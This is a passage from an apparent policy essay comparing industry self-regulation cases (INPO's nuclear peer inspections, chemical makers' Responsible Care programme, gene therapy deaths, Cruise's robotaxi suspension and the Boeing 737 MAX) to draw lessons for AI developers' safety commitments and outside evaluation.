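The Kemeny Commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter federal rules. About two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

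INPO describes its current work in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and around 375 staff, some of them on loan from the utilities. Dues depend on how many sites and reactors a member has, and average about $5 million per member. Most of the board are chief executives of member companies. No single utility controls the inspectors, so INPO is independent of each plant it inspects, though not of the industry as a whole.

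The fullest outside description comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other plants for that one inspection. The last group could not come from the utility under review.

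An inspection took five to six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down.

When the inspectors find a serious enough gap, they record it as an "area for improvement", as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The plant replies with a plan, and INPO checks whether the plant has carried it out. If a plant is struggling, INPO also sends help, often from a plant that does the same job well. Since 2021 it has sent smaller teams to plants that perform well and larger ones to those that do not, and between visits its staff check each plant's monthly data for signs of decline.

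INPO also gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A grade of 5 means problems bad enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Each autumn, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all the utilities, 26 at the time, in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The oil spill commission wrote that the meeting was not meant to shame anyone, but it was probably uncomfortable to explain a 4 to 25 peers whose own plants depended on public confidence in nuclear power.

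Grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Members that buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company owned by the utilities it insures, have told INPO to share their inspection reports with the insurer. The insurer looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant, and the results influence members' rates. This changes a careless utility's incentives much as customers who avoid careless developers did in the worked model, but the public doesn't have to read anything. The compulsory insurance that Trout proposes for AI developers would ideally come from a similar company, owned by the few developers it covers.

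If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member. The chemical industry's safety code of the 1980s at first had no comparable inspections to support it.

### Private grades and public inspections

INPO shares a plant's results only with the plant's managers, the utility's top executives, the insurer, and the annual meeting of chief executives. When it passes on a useful lesson to other plants, it removes the name of the site. Members may not use the reports to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO asks them to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

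INPO keeps its findings secret because its inspectors depend on frank answers. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that a crew skips steps if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a courtroom. Secrecy probably makes inspections more revealing, but it also prevents customers, neighbours and voters from using the findings to judge a plant. INPO therefore fits only part of the evidence claim, because it gives the firms trusted evidence about one another but gives very little to anyone else.

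The NRC carries out its own inspections and publishes most of what it finds, which gives the public another source of information. INPO meets NRC officials regularly, shares operating data with them and tells them if it finds serious problems at a plant. If it discovers that a utility has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. The American system therefore combines a confidential inspector, to whom staff can speak freely, with a public one that can punish utilities. AI developers have no public inspector of that kind, so the right of outside evaluators to publish matters more in AI than in nuclear power.

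### Peach Bottom, 1987

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, wrote the main study of INPO's early years, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to what the utilities learned from Three Mile Island, that each company's future depended on how well the worst of the others ran its reactors. Rees thought this shared danger made executives willing to accept inspection and put pressure on one another. He also described a case in which the pressure failed for years.

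The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO repeatedly criticised the plant in the 1980s and raised its concerns with the company's senior managers, who did little about them. In March 1987, the NRC received reports that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. Investigators also learned that some had played video games and thrown paper balls at one another on shift. On 31 March, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down, the first time it had closed a plant because of its operators' behaviour.

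INPO became more effective after that. Early in 1988, its president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric an assessment that called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He put much of the blame on senior management and judged the company's recovery plan inadequate. Executives from other utilities backed him. They had a lot to lose if the NRC decided that the whole industry tolerated such behaviour. Within months, Philadelphia Electric's president and chairman had left. The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

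INPO understood the plant's management better than the NRC did, and once Philadelphia Electric had to listen, INPO's criticism went beyond the sleeping operators to the executives who had let the plant decline. But INPO could not make the company listen on its own. Only the NRC could order a shutdown, which cost the company money every day the plant was closed.

Peach Bottom shows that an inspector can find a serious problem, report it to the right people and still fail to change anything. Evaluators who report an AI developer's weaknesses only to its executives could face the same difficulty. But one failure cannot show that INPO's private pressure was useless without the regulator, because nobody hears about the plants whose managers fixed their problems after a bad grade.

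### Better plants, and several possible reasons

INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that self-regulation had transformed the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Plants do run much better than they did. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO reports that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. At the end of 2024, the typical plant was able to produce more than 93% of its maximum output.

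Figures from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, allow a comparison over a longer period. They measure reactors' output as a share of what the reactors could have produced at full power all year.

| Year | Share of maximum output produced |
|---|---|
| 1978, the year before the accident | 65% |
| 1980, INPO's first full year | 56% |
| 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom shutdown | 57% |
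| 1990 | 66% |
| 2000 | 88% |

If INPO alone caused the improvement, it took a long time to work. Reactors were no more productive in 1987 than when INPO began, and did not pass their 1978 level until 1990. A slow start isn't surprising, since INPO first had to invent its inspections and the utilities had to make expensive repairs in the 1980s. But the largest gains came in the late 1990s, when several other things were also changing.

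Many states opened their electricity markets to competition around that time, and utilities sold many reactors to large companies that specialised in running them. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes were associated with a rise of about 10% in the reactors' output. Some of the worst plants also closed, which raised the industry average. The NRC had meanwhile tightened its rules on training and equipment, and operators had gained decades of experience.

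Output is an imperfect measure of safety. A badly run plant tends to break down, so safety and output often improve together, but a company can also raise output for a while by putting off a repair. Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure, though they too have many simultaneous causes. Because every American utility joined INPO, there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison. The oil spill commission, which admired INPO, wrote cautiously that the industry had changed "reportedly with significant, positive results".

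The best argument that INPO helped is that researchers and officials can trace how. It makes utilities report failures quickly, passes the lessons to every plant, and checks on its next visit whether each has acted on them. That would have directly addressed what went wrong between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. It is reasonable to think INPO contributed to the gains, but nobody can say how much. Its recent record is mixed. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows, and INPO says its goal of halving the number of significant failures from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

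### How far AI developers resemble utilities

Peer inspection worked in nuclear power under particular conditions, and AI developers meet few of them. People who write about AI policy often look to nuclear power for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, describes the writing on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on what worked for reactors.

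| Condition | American nuclear utilities | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Little direct competition | Yes in 1979, less so now | No |
| Similar machines | Yes | Partly |
| A regulator that can close a plant | Yes | No American equivalent |
| Every firm belongs | Yes | No |
| A shared insurer that sees the results | Yes | No |

In 1979, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, and state regulators let them charge customers for reasonable costs. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to maintain a valve, and it could recover most of the cost of a safety repair from its customers. Cutting corners would have won it few customers from other utilities, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had an easier problem than an AI equivalent would.

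INPO has survived the growth in competition since then, and says that operators still value sharing what they learn, even where they now compete. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at reactors sold to companies in competitive markets, and improved by most measures. This suggests that peer inspection can continue under moderate competition once firms are used to it. It is weaker evidence that fierce competitors could start peer inspection, since the habits, staff and insurance arrangements all dated from the years of local monopoly.

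The second condition, similar machines, holds better for AI. American power reactors come in two main types, both cooled by ordinary water, so a lesson from one plant usually applies to many. Leading AI models also share many features, including some weaknesses. But a developer may replace its best model several times in two years, while a reactor changes little. An inspection of the developer's procedures would therefore stay useful longer than an inspection of any one model.

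Lending staff for inspections would be harder for AI developers than for nuclear operators, because a researcher who spent two weeks inside a rival might learn how to train a better model. An engineer from one power station can learn almost anything about another without costing its owner a sale. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided that risk in their 2025 tests by staying outside each other's offices, but they learned little about how the other company worked. An AI institute would probably have to rely on permanent inspectors who agree not to join a developer for some time after they leave.

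The Frontier Model Forum also does not include every frontier developer. If it began to grade its members, one that did badly could simply leave, whereas a utility that left INPO would worry its insurer and draw the NRC's attention.

The largest difference is that no American agency licenses AI models or can close a developer for careless conduct. An AI institute facing a case like Peach Bottom would therefore have only peer pressure to rely on, which failed at Peach Bottom. Even the nuclear industry may not be able to count on its regulator indefinitely. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable where participants discussed how events over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. One suggestion was that INPO and other industry bodies could publicly support a strong regulator.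 INPO avoids lobbying for nuclear power because doing so could damage its credibility, but it has a good reason to make an exception for the NRC, whose authority makes INPO's warnings hard to ignore.

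## Chemical makers after Bhopal: a code without penalties

Five years after Three Mile Island, American chemical makers faced the same kind of threat as the nuclear operators, when a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the rest. They too set up a programme of common standards, but for years no outsider checked whether members met them. Many chemical firms also stayed out of the programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they could not do in nuclear power.

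### Bhopal and the other chemical makers

On 3 December 1984, a poisonous gas called methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates reach 20,000. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, but ordinary precautions would probably have limited the harm. Managers had switched off the refrigeration unit that should have kept the chemical cold, and a tower for burning escaping gas was out of service.

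Other chemical makers had nothing to do with the leak, but they suffered for it. One insurance broker said that underwriters now treated even harmless chemical operations as if they were another Bhopal. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled learning that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Bhopal was the most prominent of several accidents in those years, so it doesn't account for the whole fall. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

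Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett defined shared reputation more exactly in 2002. Firms share a "reputation commons" when one firm's conduct changes what observers think of the others. Any of the firms can damage it, much as one farmer can overgraze a common pasture. Their reputations are separate if observers can judge each firm by its own conduct.

Firms can also share penalties when officials cannot tell who was at fault. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The government could not establish which firms had contributed to the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee.

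Congress responded to Bhopal in 1986 with a law that made plants tell the public about the dangerous chemicals they stored and released. Publishing these figures costs a company far less than rebuilding a plant, so the law is a poor example of regulatory overreaction. Stricter rules on preventing accidents followed in the 1990s. The 1986 law also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of plants' pollution that researchers later used to check the industry's promises.

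### What members promised

The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbours. The codes contained more than 100 recommended practices.

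The codes required members to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. For example, members had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each member chose the amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, whereas the nuclear institute sent in its own inspectors. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Competition law limited how far the association could punish members, and it also wanted to keep them. It relied instead on helping slow members and on meetings where executives could press one another to do better. A board member described this as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

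### How investors reacted to other firms' accidents

Barnett and King measured shared reputation through share prices. If investors expect an accident at one company to bring new rules or lost sales for the whole industry, competitors' shares should fall too.

They found 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they looked at the other firms with chemical operations, 735 over the whole period. They estimated how each firm's shares would normally have moved with the stock market, then compared this with how they actually moved over the next five days. The table shows the average effect on firms in the same line of business.

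| When the accident happened | Loss in other firms' share value |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

If an accident at another company's plant cut the value of a $10 billion company by 1.1%, the company would lose about $110 million. Over the whole period, a firm that had an average accident of its own lost about 1.4%.

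The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least certain, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. The drop after 1989 is based on more data, but many things besides the programme changed in the 1990s. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the drop, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain it. They also found that the drop was concentrated in accidents at member firms, which makes the programme a more likely cause than a general return of confidence.

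When another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members' shares. Members therefore paid for a public good. The programme limited the damage their accidents did to everyone else, and companies that never joined got the same protection for free.

### Whether members polluted less

Calmer investors would be good news if members had also become cleaner and safer. King and Lenox tested this with pollution figures from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and product.

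The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business and improved more slowly. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so an association that quoted only its members' progress could have made the programme look like a success.

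Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. For instance, they may have reported their pollution more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox therefore ran a version of the test that removes lasting differences between firms. When they compared firms' performance relative to their industry this way, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this version relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not sped up members' progress.

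Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied the same problem over a longer period, 1988 to 2001, with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They looked for factors that influence whether a company joins but should not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining the programme costs Dow less, but its plant in Louisiana is no cleaner as a result. The method therefore assumes that a company does not copy improvements from one plant to another.

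Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions.

The size of that effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by the same two economists, used a smaller sample and found no reliable average difference between members and non-members. It showed a 7–9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis. None of this work found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average, one of its stated aims.

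### Fewer accidents, with some doubt

The results on accidents are better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants versus 1.12 at other plants, but members tended to run more dangerous plants. After adjusting for this and for firms' reasons for joining, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a cut of 69%.

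That estimate implies that members would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other firms. It also meets only a loose standard of statistical significance, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. A simpler method, which matches member plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure may be much too high.

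Finger and Gamper-Rabindran sensibly suggest that safety might have improved while pollution did not because members kept the promises that paid for themselves. A company that avoids an explosion also avoids lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and its workers have good reason to cooperate. Managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law at the time did not limit several of the chemicals in question, so a company might save nothing by releasing less of them.

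### How the weakest members can hide

A company can free-ride on an industry programme by staying out, or by joining and doing very little. Suppose that taking part properly costs a firm $10 million and adds $100 million to the value of the whole industry. A company with a fifth of the industry gains $20 million and will take part even if nobody else does. A company with a hundredth of it gains only $1 million, so it would rather leave the work to others. In practice, large companies, well-known ones and those that made little besides chemicals joined most often, which fits this pattern. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) also found evidence that firms took part to keep a generally useful programme going, not to get benefits reserved for members.

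Dirty companies also had a reason to join, because a careless company looks much like a careful one once both have signed the same principles. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders can't easily show otherwise.

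Meanwhile, the programme gave the public a friendlier view of the industry. Members held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears because the company had been open with him. Barnett and King think this kind of contact explains their results. People who already know what a plant does and what could go wrong learn little about dangers elsewhere from a small accident there.

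Barnett and King suggested that the programme worked through communication rather than better conduct. They did not measure how much members communicated, so this is a reasonable guess. They relied on studies of pollution and wrote before the evidence on accidents appeared. That evidence suggests that members' plants may have become safer, in which case investors would have been right to worry less about the rest of the industry when one company had an accident. Both explanations could be partly true.

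Whichever is correct, investors' calm did not depend on lower pollution, because members had not cut their pollution faster than other firms. An industry can therefore reduce the risk of a backlash without keeping all its promises. In the worked model, the threat of a backlash was one of the few things that discouraged firms from weakening their commitments, so a programme that removes the threat without improving conduct makes weakening them more attractive.

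### Outside certification

Research articles reporting that Responsible Care had not reduced members' pollution helped to change the programme and its leadership. By 2002, the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed independent certification.

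*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, tests whether certification reduced the number or severity of accidents by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. The data cover 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. The average effect was statistically insignificant. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest improvement, but it does not support the idea that certification alone made members much safer.

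The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, but a company can have good procedures on paper and still run an old, leaking plant. Members may also have made the easier safety improvements before 2005, leaving less for certification to achieve.

The American Chemistry Council says its members' employee safety record was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall in 2024. This may reflect real care, but it may also reflect which companies are members. The figure also covers injuries to employees, so it doesn't measure pollution.

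### Lessons for AI commitments

Responsible Care is a warning against judging voluntary AI commitments by how reassuring they are. If AI developers adopted a common code and the political pressure on them eased, the code might have made them more careful or only improved their image, and nobody could tell which without evidence about each developer's conduct. A code that improved their image would also give them less reason to pay for that evidence.

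The chemical makers' record also suggests that, without enforcement, AI developers are most likely to keep promises that serve their own interests. A promise to protect models from theft resembles accident prevention, because the developer is guarding its own property. Delaying a profitable release is more like pollution control, since the developer gives up revenue and other people receive most of the benefit. Outside evaluators would be most useful for promises of this second kind, and they would need to check what a developer did as well as its written procedures.

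King and Lenox concluded that such programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each firm and have no stake in the verdict. They could do their research only because the law required chemical plants to publish their emissions. There is no similar public record of how carefully AI developers test their models, so a similar study of AI would have to rely on what developers chose to release.

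In some respects AI developers should find cooperation easier than chemical makers did. A handful of companies can watch one another more closely than 180 can, and each has a larger stake in their joint reputation. OpenAI, Google and Meta are also household names, so the public may judge them separately. That would weaken the shared reputation that led chemical makers to cooperate, but it would also give each developer more to gain from being known as careful.

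The comparison is less encouraging because federal agencies already inspected chemical plants and fined them for unsafe conditions, and accidents fell under that supervision. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that governments should treat an industry's own programme as an addition to regulation. AI developers work under far fewer binding safety rules, so a code as loose as the early Responsible Care could easily achieve less for AI than it did for chemicals.

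## Gene therapy, robotaxis and an airliner: who pays for one firm's failure

Nuclear operators and chemical makers suffered for accidents at other companies, but rivals sometimes escape. When a robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, California took the operator's cars off the road but took no action against its main competitor. After a death in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the whole field was supervised more closely. Two airliner crashes in 2018 and 2019 hurt Boeing far more than any other company, but they also led to new rules for other American manufacturers. Comparing these cases helps explain when a failure at one AI developer would harm the rest.

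### A test for overreaction

A response to a failure can cost more than the risk it removes. Suppose a rule costs an industry $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 4% to 1%. It prevents an average of $30 million of harm a year, so it costs more than it saves. If it also prevents $25 million of smaller accidents a year, it is worth having. The calculation should also include any harm the rule does to the public, such as delaying a treatment by a year.

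Officials often can't tell at first which firms were careless, so we can't expect them to spare every blameless one. A fairer test is whether they could have spared careful firms, or lifted the restrictions sooner, without leaving people in much more danger.

A response is therefore an overreaction if the losses it was expected to cause exceeded the harm it was likely to prevent, or if a narrower or shorter response would have prevented nearly as much harm with much smaller losses. The test depends on what officials could have known at the time, so a precaution is not an overreaction just because the accident they feared never happened.

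### Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited liver disease. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used a modified virus to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into his liver. His immune system reacted far more strongly than other patients' had, and he died of multiple organ failure four days later.

Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said Jesse Gelsinger should never have received the treatment because his liver was working too poorly for him to qualify, according to a newspaper report reproduced in LittleSis' *Investigated by Jesse Gelsinger Gene Therapy Death / Penn Medicine*. Another warning was that two monkeys had died with similar liver damage, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, a later review. The researchers reported two monkey deaths nearly a year after the monkey study ended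 and more than a month after Gelsinger died, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*.

The researchers admitted that they should have told the FDA sooner about earlier patients' reactions, but denied that the delay led to Gelsinger's death, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000). They may have been right, since the FDA might have let the trial continue anyway. But if the FDA was right that the condition of his liver made him ineligible, his death was a preventable failure, because excluding him would have required almost no sacrifice.

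On 21 January 2000, the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials, as Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. The agency listed 18 "serious deficiencies" in how the institute had supervised Gelsinger's trial. The university eventually closed the programme and paid the government $514,000 to settle the case. James Wilson, who had led the trial, accepted five years of restrictions on his human research.

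The investigation then spread to other laboratories. According to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, officials found that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years. Researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these cases, fewer than 6%. The treatments didn't necessarily cause these cases, since some volunteers may have become ill from the diseases they already had. But late reporting was normal across the field, so officials had good reason to tighten monitoring everywhere.

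Neither response looks like an overreaction. The suspension covered one institute whose supervision had failed, and the closer monitoring addressed a fault that many laboratories shared. It would be easier to be sure about the monitoring with a good estimate of its cost.

### The leukaemia cases and the trial numbers

In France, doctors learned in August 2002 and January 2003 that two children had developed a leukaemia-like illness after gene therapy successfully treated their severe immune disorder. The treatment used a retrovirus, which inserts the new gene into a patient's DNA. In some patients, it inserted the gene next to one that can cause cancer. According to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*, five of 20 patients eventually developed leukaemia and one of them died.

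In January 2003, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, it eased the halt in April after its advisers discussed safeguards. The halt affected researchers who had done nothing wrong, and it may have delayed treatment for people with deadly diseases. But those researchers were using the same technique, and nobody yet knew how many more patients would fall ill. The halt was also short and did not cover other kinds of gene therapy, so it was probably not an overreaction.

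Popular accounts often attribute a much larger effect to Gelsinger's death. Live Science titled its article *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* says his death and the leukaemia cases together basically brought development to a halt.

Researchers kept starting gene therapy trials after 1999, but the field grew very little for about a decade. *Gene therapies development*, a review covering 1989 to 2015, counts 117 trials at a peak in 1999 and 120 at the next peak in 2008. The number fell between 2009 and 2012, then reached 163 in 2015.

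Gelsinger's death cannot explain all of that lost growth. The leukaemia cases began less than three years later and may have done more lasting damage, because better supervision could not stop a retrovirus from inserting itself beside the wrong gene, and researchers had to redesign the treatment itself. Many early treatments also didn't work very well. The dip after 2008 came too long after both setbacks for either to be an obvious cause.

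Trial numbers are also a poor guide to funding. Almost 95% of the trials were in early phases, which usually need far fewer patients and much less money than the final ones. Investors could have withdrawn a lot of money while universities kept starting small studies, so the financial damage may have been worse than it looks from the trial numbers.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise was the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Smart Cities Dive reported that it then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

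A careful robotaxi might still have hit the pedestrian, but it would not have dragged her if it had stayed still after the collision. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to such a collision. It had made the change within weeks, which suggests that the precaution was practical.

Cruise made matters worse the next morning, when its staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the suspension order, as quoted by VentureBeat, Cruise showed the officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had then moved again. The officials learned this from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

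Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, gave a kinder account. According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that staff had meant to play the whole video at their meetings with regulators, but poor internet connections sometimes prevented this. Staff had decided to let the "video speak for itself". Even on that account, Cruise never told regulators directly about the most serious part of the accident. The firm blamed Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its duty to disclose.

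On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within days, Cruise had taken its entire fleet off the road, including in other states (Fortune, 2023). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to IoT World Today. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the accident, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

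GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). GM (2024) gave time, cost and growing competition as its reasons. Those problems existed before the accident, so not all of the $10 billion can be blamed on the accident. But Cruise had lost a year it could have used to catch up.

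Cruise's main rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. San Francisco's city attorney wanted the state to go further than suspending Cruise and reverse its approval for the unlimited expansion of driverless cars in general (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). That would have restricted Waymo because of Cruise's failure. Instead, Waymo kept operating and grew quickly.

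| Date | Waymo's service |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 rides a week |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week, in 10 American cities |
| October 2026 | Operating in 15 American cities |

Liberal.gr's *Waymo* gives the paid-ride figures, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) gives the others. In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Investors also stayed calm, putting $16 billion into Waymo at a $126 billion valuation in February 2026, according to Infobae, although the part of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

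The growth does not prove that Waymo gained from Cruise's collapse, since Waymo was also improving its cars and entering cities where Cruise had never operated. But the accident did not slow Waymo for long. Federal agencies have since investigated Waymo over how its own cars behave around school buses.

California could treat the companies separately because each had its own permits and driving software. The state also collects figures on each company's service. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles. That count includes the lightest contact, so it is hard to compare with figures for human drivers, but officials can use it to see whether the company is getting better or worse.

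The DMV was justified in suspending Cruise, because it could not supervise a company that left the worst part of an accident out of its account. A ban on all robotaxis would have been much harder to justify. Officials had no evidence that Waymo's cars would also drag someone, and they could have asked Waymo to demonstrate what its cars did after a collision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The plane's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The software relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

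On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines plane, and 157 people died.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls the deaths preventable. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but much of it is based on Boeing's own documents. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing still delivered the plane with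 that weakness, and had mentions of the software removed from the pilots' manual.

The documents also support the claim that firms are tempted to weaken their safety commitments. Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. Much of the pressure came from competition with Airbus, although Boeing might have wanted to save that money even without a rival.

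#### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner, but it does not do all the checking itself. Congress had encouraged it to delegate the work to manufacturers' employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. This makes some sense, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the government can hire fewer of its own.

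At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives. They are supposed to act for the FAA while working for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Four representatives knew about the test pilot's 10-second reaction, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

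Staying silent broke no rule in some of these cases, so better enforcement alone would not have solved the problem. The representatives also needed a duty to report serious dangers, and protection from their managers when they reported them. An evaluator working inside an AI developer would need the same, although one with an outside employer would have less to fear.

#### What Boeing and Airbus lost or gained

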